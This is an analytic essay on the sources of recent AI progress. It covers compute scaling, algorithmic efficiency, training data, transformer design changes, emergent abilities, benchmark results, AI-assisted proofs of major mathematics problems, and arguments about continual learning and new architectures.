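A single number hides differences between models. Claude models, for example, are better at coding and worse with images than their overall level predicts. The number also reflects the faults of the benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning, but it is good enough to show the overall pace. The best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If 24 points on the index correspond to the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 0.68 units a year, so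 the faster pace has continued.

Ho and colleagues also estimated what compute contributes. Within a family of models trained in the same way, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data to estimate k, which averaged 0.168. At that rate, multiplying compute by ten adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, to a model's score. That would raise GPT-4's score from 1.60 to 1.99. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, so it gained about as much as expected from its extra compute, and perhaps slightly more. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reaches the same conclusion from a trend fitted to eight Llama 3 models. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because a tenfold increase in compute improves a model less than they had hoped, and because other methods had become much cheaper.

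GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. With k at 0.168, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute, to get the same improvement. Using the values of k from individual Llama families gives estimates from 16 to about 106 times. Part of GPT-5's advantage also comes from using more computation to answer each question, which the formula doesn't account for.

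Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times its training compute. Tripling compute adds about 0.18 units by the formula, but o3 is 0.91 units above GPT-4. So about four-fifths of the gain came from other things, including reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning. Compute still helped indirectly, because OpenAI needed it to run the experiments that led to these improvements.

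### Expressing a better method as extra compute

Researchers compare the gains from better methods with the gains from more compute by estimating how much compute a method saves. If a new method reaches the old performance with a third of the compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of three. Multiplying the actual compute by this gain gives "effective compute". If developers used five times as much compute as the year before, with methods three times as efficient, effective compute would rise 15-fold.

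The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used over 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period. Actual compute grew about ten-million-fold, so it accounted for over 60% of the combined gain, measured in powers of ten.

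*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a higher figure. On its capability scale, the frontier rose by 0.297 units a year with compute held fixed. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by about six each year, or e^(0.297/0.168), where 0.168 is k, the number of units gained when compute is multiplied by e. This figure is sensitive to k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold gain a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50.

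The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks, then measured how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach each level had fallen. It fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level and 57 in a weighted average, with individual levels ranging from 2 to nearly 30,000. Scher's guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

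One reason for the gap is that developers who follow can train on the leader's outputs, which makes catching up easier than leading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the old example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT's developers could do that only because someone had already trained BERT. So a high rate of catching up indicates how quickly rivals can copy a model, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the best models will improve.

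A reader commenting on the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* post objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, and the reader withdrew the objection. The same reader argued that later models may have trained more specifically for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more when they answer. Both points seem right, but the reader still forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the next year, close to Scher's forecast.

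The estimates also rest on weak data, because companies rarely disclose training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies efficiency improves 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, a year. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's essay, concedes that the study wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. One critic has shown that the true rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than estimated. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

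### Taking the improvements out one at a time

All of those estimates are inferred from finished models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead trained small models with and without particular improvements to see which accounted for the 22,000-fold gain.

Researchers started with a small transformer and changed one component at a time: the activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer), the way the network represents word order, the rescaling that keeps numbers in a sensible range, the schedule for the size of training adjustments, and the optimiser that calculates those adjustments. Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference. Together with the transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the main kind of recurrent network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold,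 so their effects partly overlapped.

Even with allowances for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers, the total gain at this scale was about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

The missing gain might come from improvements that matter more at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: LSTMs, transformers with early-style components, and modern transformers. The largest had 29 million parameters. For each kind, they fitted the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9:

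L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for early transformers and 0.093 for modern ones. Halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a modern transformer. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer raised the exponent much more than six years of improvements to the transformer's components, which barely changed it.

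The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the run. Here is what the fitted curves imply for early-style transformers with a good balance between parameters and text:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need to match it |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 60 times |
| 10²⁰ | 280 times |
| 10²² | 1,300 times |

Only the first row is within reach of the LSTM experiments, and the others are extrapolations.

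The other change whose benefit grew with scale was the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this benefit from the published formulas. Developers who followed Kaplan's rule trained models that were too big on too little text, and the waste grew with the compute budget. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, switching to Chinchilla's rule cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. At 10²⁵ FLOP, their formula gives a factor of about 46 for a developer still using Kaplan's rule.

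For a model of 2023, the whole reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360× | 100% |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 before reaching 22,000, which could come from better data, better tokenizers or improvements that nobody tested.

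The main conclusion is more reliable than the numbers. In every version of the calculation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total. But the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000 if the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller and the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost none learning how to scale LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. Earlier studies disagreed about whether architecture affects the exponent, although one on speech also found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

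### If nothing like the transformer follows

These results also show that a yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year and invent nothing. Their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it would stay at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. Anyone who extrapolated the 63% rate would be predicting new inventions from growth in compute alone.

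If no comparable change follows, pretraining will keep improving along its current curve, and each halving of the removable loss will take another 1,700-fold increase in compute. That would take about four and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year, and more than six if it grows 3.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a slowdown in compute would slow much of what people call algorithmic progress. They suggest that large future gains may depend on fundamentally new architectures.

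This study is the strongest quantitative evidence that replacing an architecture can produce very large gains, but it is much weaker evidence that progress now requires another replacement. It stops in 2023, measures only how well models predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning. Since then, the best models have improved faster than before, and that improvement did not come from any published replacement for the transformer. One of the two big gains came from Chinchilla's rule, which changed nothing in the network and so wasn't architectural.

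A better architecture might also be hard to recognise. If its advantage appears only at scale, it could look no better than a transformer, or even worse, in a small experiment. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. Only a few companies can afford the large tests needed to tell which ideas work.

### How much came from better data

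Ho thinks better algorithms alone can't explain a tenfold gain every year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Yet the two networks are fairly similar. He suspects much of the difference comes from the training data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer text with those from newer training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave the same improvement as using 12.0 times as much compute. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model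 from the research institute Ai2, gave the same improvement as using 3.7 times as much.

Patel and Han report that changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7). Gundlach and colleagues saw the same kind of overlap between components.

The result is evidence against the idea that compute alone can replace text. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most later collections are different selections from Common Crawl, made with increasingly good filters. Filtering can find the best pages in a fixed archive, but it can't keep improving the selection forever, and a very strict filter leaves so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times.

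The balance may be different for large models. Patel and Han note that a small network has little capacity and suffers more from bad text, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still benefit from the useful parts. Their tests also left out synthetic data and newly collected expert writing, which have become much more important. They also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure for many design changes. When a training run uses thousands of chips for months, the calculations can become unstable or the chips can run out of memory. Changes that prevent this look almost worthless in a small experiment, but the large run would fail without them.

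### What has changed inside the transformer

Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters and usually describe the design. In 2025 and 2026 they reported many design changes, mostly to make large models cheaper to train and run.

Mixture-of-experts has become standard in the largest open models. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on other researchers' estimates, put the saving in training compute at about half.

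Developers have also reduced the computation and memory that attention needs. In the original design, doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 use sparse attention, in which a small, fast component selects the earlier tokens that seem relevant and the main attention step processes only those. Llama 3 uses a simpler method, grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some stored information between parallel attention calculations.

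In Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model from Alibaba, three out of every four layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent step that carries a fixed-size summary from token to token. The computation this step needs per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The remaining layers keep full attention, so the model can still look up exact details that the summary might have lost.

Optimisers have changed as well. The developers of Kimi K2 trained it with a version of Muon, which adjusts whole tables of parameters together, whereas the older Adam optimiser adjusts each parameter separately.

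Here is how these changes fit the three meanings of "new architecture":

| Change | Replaces the transformer? | Adds a structural part? | New only as an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | No | Yes, but in use by 2022 | No |
| Sparse attention | No | A small one, for selecting tokens | Mostly |
| Grouped-query attention | No | No | Yes |
| Hybrid layers | In part | Yes | No |
| Muon and other optimisers | No | No | Yes |
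| Better activation functions, rescaling and word-order encodings | No | No | Yes |

Hybrid layers come closest to a new architecture. If developers remove the remaining attention layers, they will have gradually replaced the transformer. But so far developers have used hybrid layers mainly to process long texts with less compute. The summary these layers keep of a text is also discarded along with it, so it isn't the lasting memory that critics of today's models usually ask for.

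All this describes models whose developers publish their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the architectures of their leading models in comparable detail. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which 80 came without training code, and several of the most expensive also came without parameter counts. These companies probably still use transformers, but that is an inference. Epoch AI finds that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match the abilities of frontier models less than a year later, so published designs are enough to reach what was recently the best performance. However, some of those open models may have been trained on closed models' outputs, and a closed laboratory could have made an architectural change that nobody outside has seen.

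## Whether scaling has produced qualitatively new abilities

A rising capability index shows that models have improved, but not whether any of their abilities are new in kind. An ability could count as qualitatively new because small models lack it and larger ones have it, because it works on tasks unlike the training data, or because it yields results that no person had reached. Adding long numbers, for instance, meets only the first of these standards. Very small models cannot do it, but people already could, and the web is full of examples.

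### Sudden jumps and harsh marking

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. Typically, models do no better than random guessing up to some size and then improve sharply. Van Duijn and colleagues give multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, which would make it risky to say what the next generation won't be able to do.

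Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, a test gives credit only if all ten are right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time then scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In this table, each row halves the error per token:

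| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 97.5% | 78% | 28% |

On the 50-token answers, the first three models all look incapable, although the third makes a quarter as many mistakes as the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a model's underlying score grows smoothly with its scale *s*, as *a* log *s* + *b*, but a test reports only whether the score is above a pass mark. The test result then jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark.

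When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo plotted the results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). That paper reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Its researchers tested models at many points during training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three measures began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The researchers therefore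 proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts.

If some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level, a text shortage could put them out of reach altogether. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the lowest possible loss after one pass over 1.4 trillion tokens is 1.892, so an ability that needed a loss of 1.89 would never appear, however large the model. But anything that lowers the loss on ordinary text should help, including repeated passes and stronger regularisation.

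Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models trained to add numbers from different random starting values. The models' results on longer sums fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure (the loss on the worst token of the answer), so some runs had learned the skill and others hadn't. Suppose 10% of runs learn it at one size and 60% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 54% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, and may mistake that for a sharp threshold. Leading developers can rarely afford to repeat a large run to check.

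At least one artificial task strictly requires a large enough model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, regardless of the metric used to score it.

The metric objection is a good reason to expect that researchers can forecast many abilities by tracking the right quantity, but a weaker reason to deny that the abilities are new. A ten-digit bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model that goes from getting 11% of whole answers right to 78% has become useful for something it couldn't do before. Scaling has produced many abilities that are new in this sense. Some of them may come from a single, more general ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* discusses as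 a rival explanation.

### Games without instructions

Exam questions resemble a lot of text on the web, so good scores on them don't show that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The first two consisted of static puzzles. The third, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in an unfamiliar interactive environment, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, then carry out a plan. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this requires exploration, planning, memory and the ability to identify a goal.

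*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that its score measures efficiency. For each level a model completes, the scorers compare its number of actions with a human baseline. Exploratory moves count as actions, so a model that completes a level by trying everything earns little credit. Each level can score up to 115%, and the total ranges from 0% to 100%.

Scores published by the ARC Prize Foundation have risen very fast. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the surrounding software used to compare developers on equal terms. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

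Context management determines how much of its own history a model receives. Software might keep recent moves in full, replace older ones with a summary, and drop the rest. Better record-keeping couldn't have taken Astra to 99.9% if its network were unable to work out new games. But the network evidently couldn't keep records well enough in the Standard harness. The ability to play these games therefore depends on both the network and the software, with 37 points of the score depending on the software. This supports the view that today's models are short of memory, but also suggests that developers can supply it for tasks of this length without a new architecture.

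The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is harder to explain. Once the format was public, developers could have built practice games in the same style, and reinforcement learning is well suited to games that a program can score. Such preparation is quite likely, though memorised solutions are unlikely because the foundation didn't publish the environments behind these scores. OpenAI also hasn't described Astra's architecture. The scores are good evidence that models can learn the rules of a new game while playing it, but weaker evidence that they can cope with tasks unlike any they have practised. To distinguish these abilities, researchers would need a test whose format no developer had seen.

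### From research problems to open ones

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Between the two results, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected it after finding errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. Even if Tier 4 had errors at that rate and the best model at launch had failed every faulty problem, it would have scored only about 9% on the sound ones.

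New public text can't explain much of this improvement, because the mathematical literature grew only slightly in 14 months. Some of it might come from solutions that developers bought from experts, or from practice on problems with known answers. Contamination is also possible, since OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that models can go beyond what people know.

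Open problems are a better test, provided they really are open. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks their status. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Bloom pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a new proof for problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged the work more or less autonomous, but noted that the literature contained similar results with similar proofs. Many of Erdős's problems have had little attention, so solving one may depend more on sustained effort than on a new kind of ability.

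That doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. Under A and B, this never happens without an outside force. Under C and D, it can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that this left the case without a force open.

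### What went into the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof after 88 hours, by which time they had written about 130 billion tokens in total, or roughly ten million words per agent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the computation cost several million dollars.

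People also guided the search. OpenAI's staff gave different statements to different groups of agents, moved agents from other problems when this one looked promising, and passed the best ideas between groups. The strategy also had human origins. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, but the force they needed wasn't smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, both OpenAI's agents and a rival pair, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, relied heavily on that work.

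As with pass@k, a huge number of attempts can turn a tiny chance of success into a good one, but blind search would have failed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens, and the agents wrote only about 10¹¹ tokens. The model must have been very good at judging which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hasn't reported giving an older model the same budget, which would show how much of the success came from the better model and how much from the search.

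Training began on 28 August and continued during the search. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method, the data or the architecture, though reinforcement learning with a proof checker is a natural guess. The result therefore doesn't show whether a plain transformer is enough.

The model may also have been trained on relevant user data. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. It says anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve the model, but it can't rule this out. It adds that the two teams' proofs differ significantly, which makes simple copying improbable.

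### What the checkers have confirmed

People can now check such results quickly with Lean, a programming language for proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they care about.

OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts in October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three further results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a rotating needle can sweep through. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the speed of algorithms. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium problem. On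 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. The same day, he and Buckmaster released a paper on Navier–Stokes without an outside force.

Here is how far the checking had got by late November 2026:

| Result | State of checking |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | Lean accepts the proof, but the written version differs from it |
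| The 722 manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to study |
| Soundness of Yang–Mills theory | Five outside physicists are satisfied with the Lean version, but OpenAI hasn't released the written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | The Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the statement and the proof |
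| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Nobody outside the team has reported checking it, and a numerical certificate that it needs is missing |

The Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, has been checked the most thoroughly of these. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that its theorem exactly matches the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

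A valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof it accompanies is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid but different proof of the same theorem. The researchers also found mismatches between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. To control a certain function's derivatives up to order m, the written proof requires m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses m + 5. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution.

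These checks show that AI systems have helped to produce results no person had reached. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the models. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood, while Claude supplied key steps that he hadn't mastered. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his claim that the work produced over 250,000 pages, so this was another very large search.

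The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On that view, the model supplied an enormous amount of skilled labour for an existing plan. That fairly describes much of this work, though probably not all of it, since Claude's contributions went beyond what Alpöge could explain. These systems can now carry out plans that specialists had left unfinished for decades, which no language model could do in 2025.

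### Abilities that have improved less

Models seem to have made little progress in explaining their proofs. The Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano as saying it "is not written for humans". In November the physicists who approved the Yang–Mills result said they didn't claim to fully understand its 1,147-page written proof. Alpöge admitted his Riemann code was "full of garbage".

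Training against automatic checks would produce this pattern, because Lean accepts any valid proof, however badly it reads. But haste may explain it equally well, since the companies were racing each other and Alpöge has promised a proper account of his proof. Nobody has measured how well the same models explain mathematics when that is the goal.

Models also haven't shown that they can solve problems where people have laid little groundwork. OpenAI's proof doesn't address the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, which requires proving that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no groundwork like Balaban's there and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". People also chose the problems in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann work, so neither result shows that a model can decide which questions are worth asking.

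These results also show no sign of lasting learning from experience. OpenAI's agents shared what they discovered through messages and prompts. When OpenAI wanted more capable agents partway through the search, it replaced the model with a version that had been trained further.

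## The case that a new architecture is needed, and the replies

Many researchers want a new architecture mainly because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. This is why OpenAI had to swap models partway through its Navier–Stokes search. Other researchers object that models need far too much data, that text leaves out most of the world, or that a transformer does too little computation per token.

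### Models stop learning when people start using them

Jerry Tworek led OpenAI's work on o1 and o3, its first reasoning models. In 2024 he thought reinforcement learning might lead by 2025 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. He left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini.

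Two large-model leads who left OpenAI and Google argue, as reported in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), that reinforcement learning teaches models the tasks researchers thought to define, while users bring vaguer problems that keep changing. When a model fails at something new, people at the laboratory collect examples and retrain it.

A deployed model can take in new information through its prompt without risking its old skills. But the prompt has limited space, so software has to summarise or delete older material as it fills up. The model can also be fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. This changes its parameters permanently, but it needs a lot of data and can wipe out old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

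A network with two parameters is enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It is then trained on a new example, in which (1, 1) should give 3. Its prediction is 2 too low, and ordinary training raises both parameters equally, to 2 and 1. The network now gets the new example right, but it outputs 2 instead of 1 for the old input. Raising only w₂, to 2, would have made both predictions correct.

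Training on the old and new examples together would also have found that solution. Developers do something similar when they train on large, mixed batches of data, but a model learning from one person's work gets its examples in a single stream.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He and his former student Khurram Javed explain how they would cure it in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The network would learn a separate step size for each parameter, so that new examples hardly change the parameters that old skills depend on. In the example above, w₁ would have a step size near zero. The network would also keep gaining new units with random starting values, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety the network began with.

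The second idea has experimental support. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), which Sutton co-wrote, found that ordinary networks trained on a long series of tasks eventually learned no better than shallow ones, while networks that kept gaining fresh units continued to learn. But this addresses the loss of the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. Javed also says developers would have to train a new language model from scratch with these methods rather than repair an existing one.

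Experiments on language models have had mixed results. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. Without access to the passage when answering, the model got 47.0% of questions right, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. However, it gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

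Adding a part to the transformer prevented this much better. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a transformer with a large table of extra parameters, of which each token uses only a few, and updated only the entries that mattered most to the new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on those facts cut the model's score on an older set of factual questions by 89%, training a small set of add-on parameters cut it by 71%, and updating the table cut it by 11%. The model learned the new facts just as well with the table. This is the best evidence here for such an addition, although the experiment covered facts and not complicated skills. Lin has since co-founded Engram, a startup that trains a company's knowledge into a model's parameters, as she and Dan Biderman explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

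Developers already have several ways around the problem. Some models accept prompts of a million tokens, but an agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second would fill that in under three hours. Written notes last longer, and better record-keeping raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3's games by 37 points. Notes suit facts better than skills, though. A programmer can write down that a company's tests take an hour much more easily than a feel for which designs will work.

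Developers can also retrain often, as Cursor does every few hours. Javed accepts that this is continual learning but finds it inefficient, because anyone teaching the model something specific competes with 100,000 other users. That is a good objection for individuals and small firms, but it is weaker for a skill that thousands of people need, since the developer can collect their examples and release an improved model.

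### How much text a person needs

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that children meet fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times as many. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes, a startup trying to close this gap, puts it at between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times.

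The comparison with children is somewhat unfair, because a model learns medicine, law and dozens of languages from its text, and no child does. In the 2023 challenge, the winning models, which used a modified transformer, trained on 100 million words or fewer. They beat some models trained on trillions of words, on tests mostly of grammar and sentence comprehension. A child-sized amount of text therefore seems enough for much of what people mean by knowing a language, but not for expert knowledge.

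Sutskever makes a stronger version of the objection in Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He says models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that this matters more than the amount of data. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and Sutskever thinks this student will probably have the better career. He also describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

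One reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Sutskever thinks that may be true of sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. He concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning. The size of the genome fits this view, since less than 800 megabytes is too little to store a large body of knowledge but plenty for a learning method.

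Sutskever says he has ideas about what that method is but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether it would need a new architecture. He also says neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make it harder for AI to match people.

The measured data savings are tiny next to the 270,000-fold gap. Even the 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues extrapolated would have to compound nearly eight times to close it. If Core Automation met its target of using 100 times less data, a 2,700-fold gap would remain.

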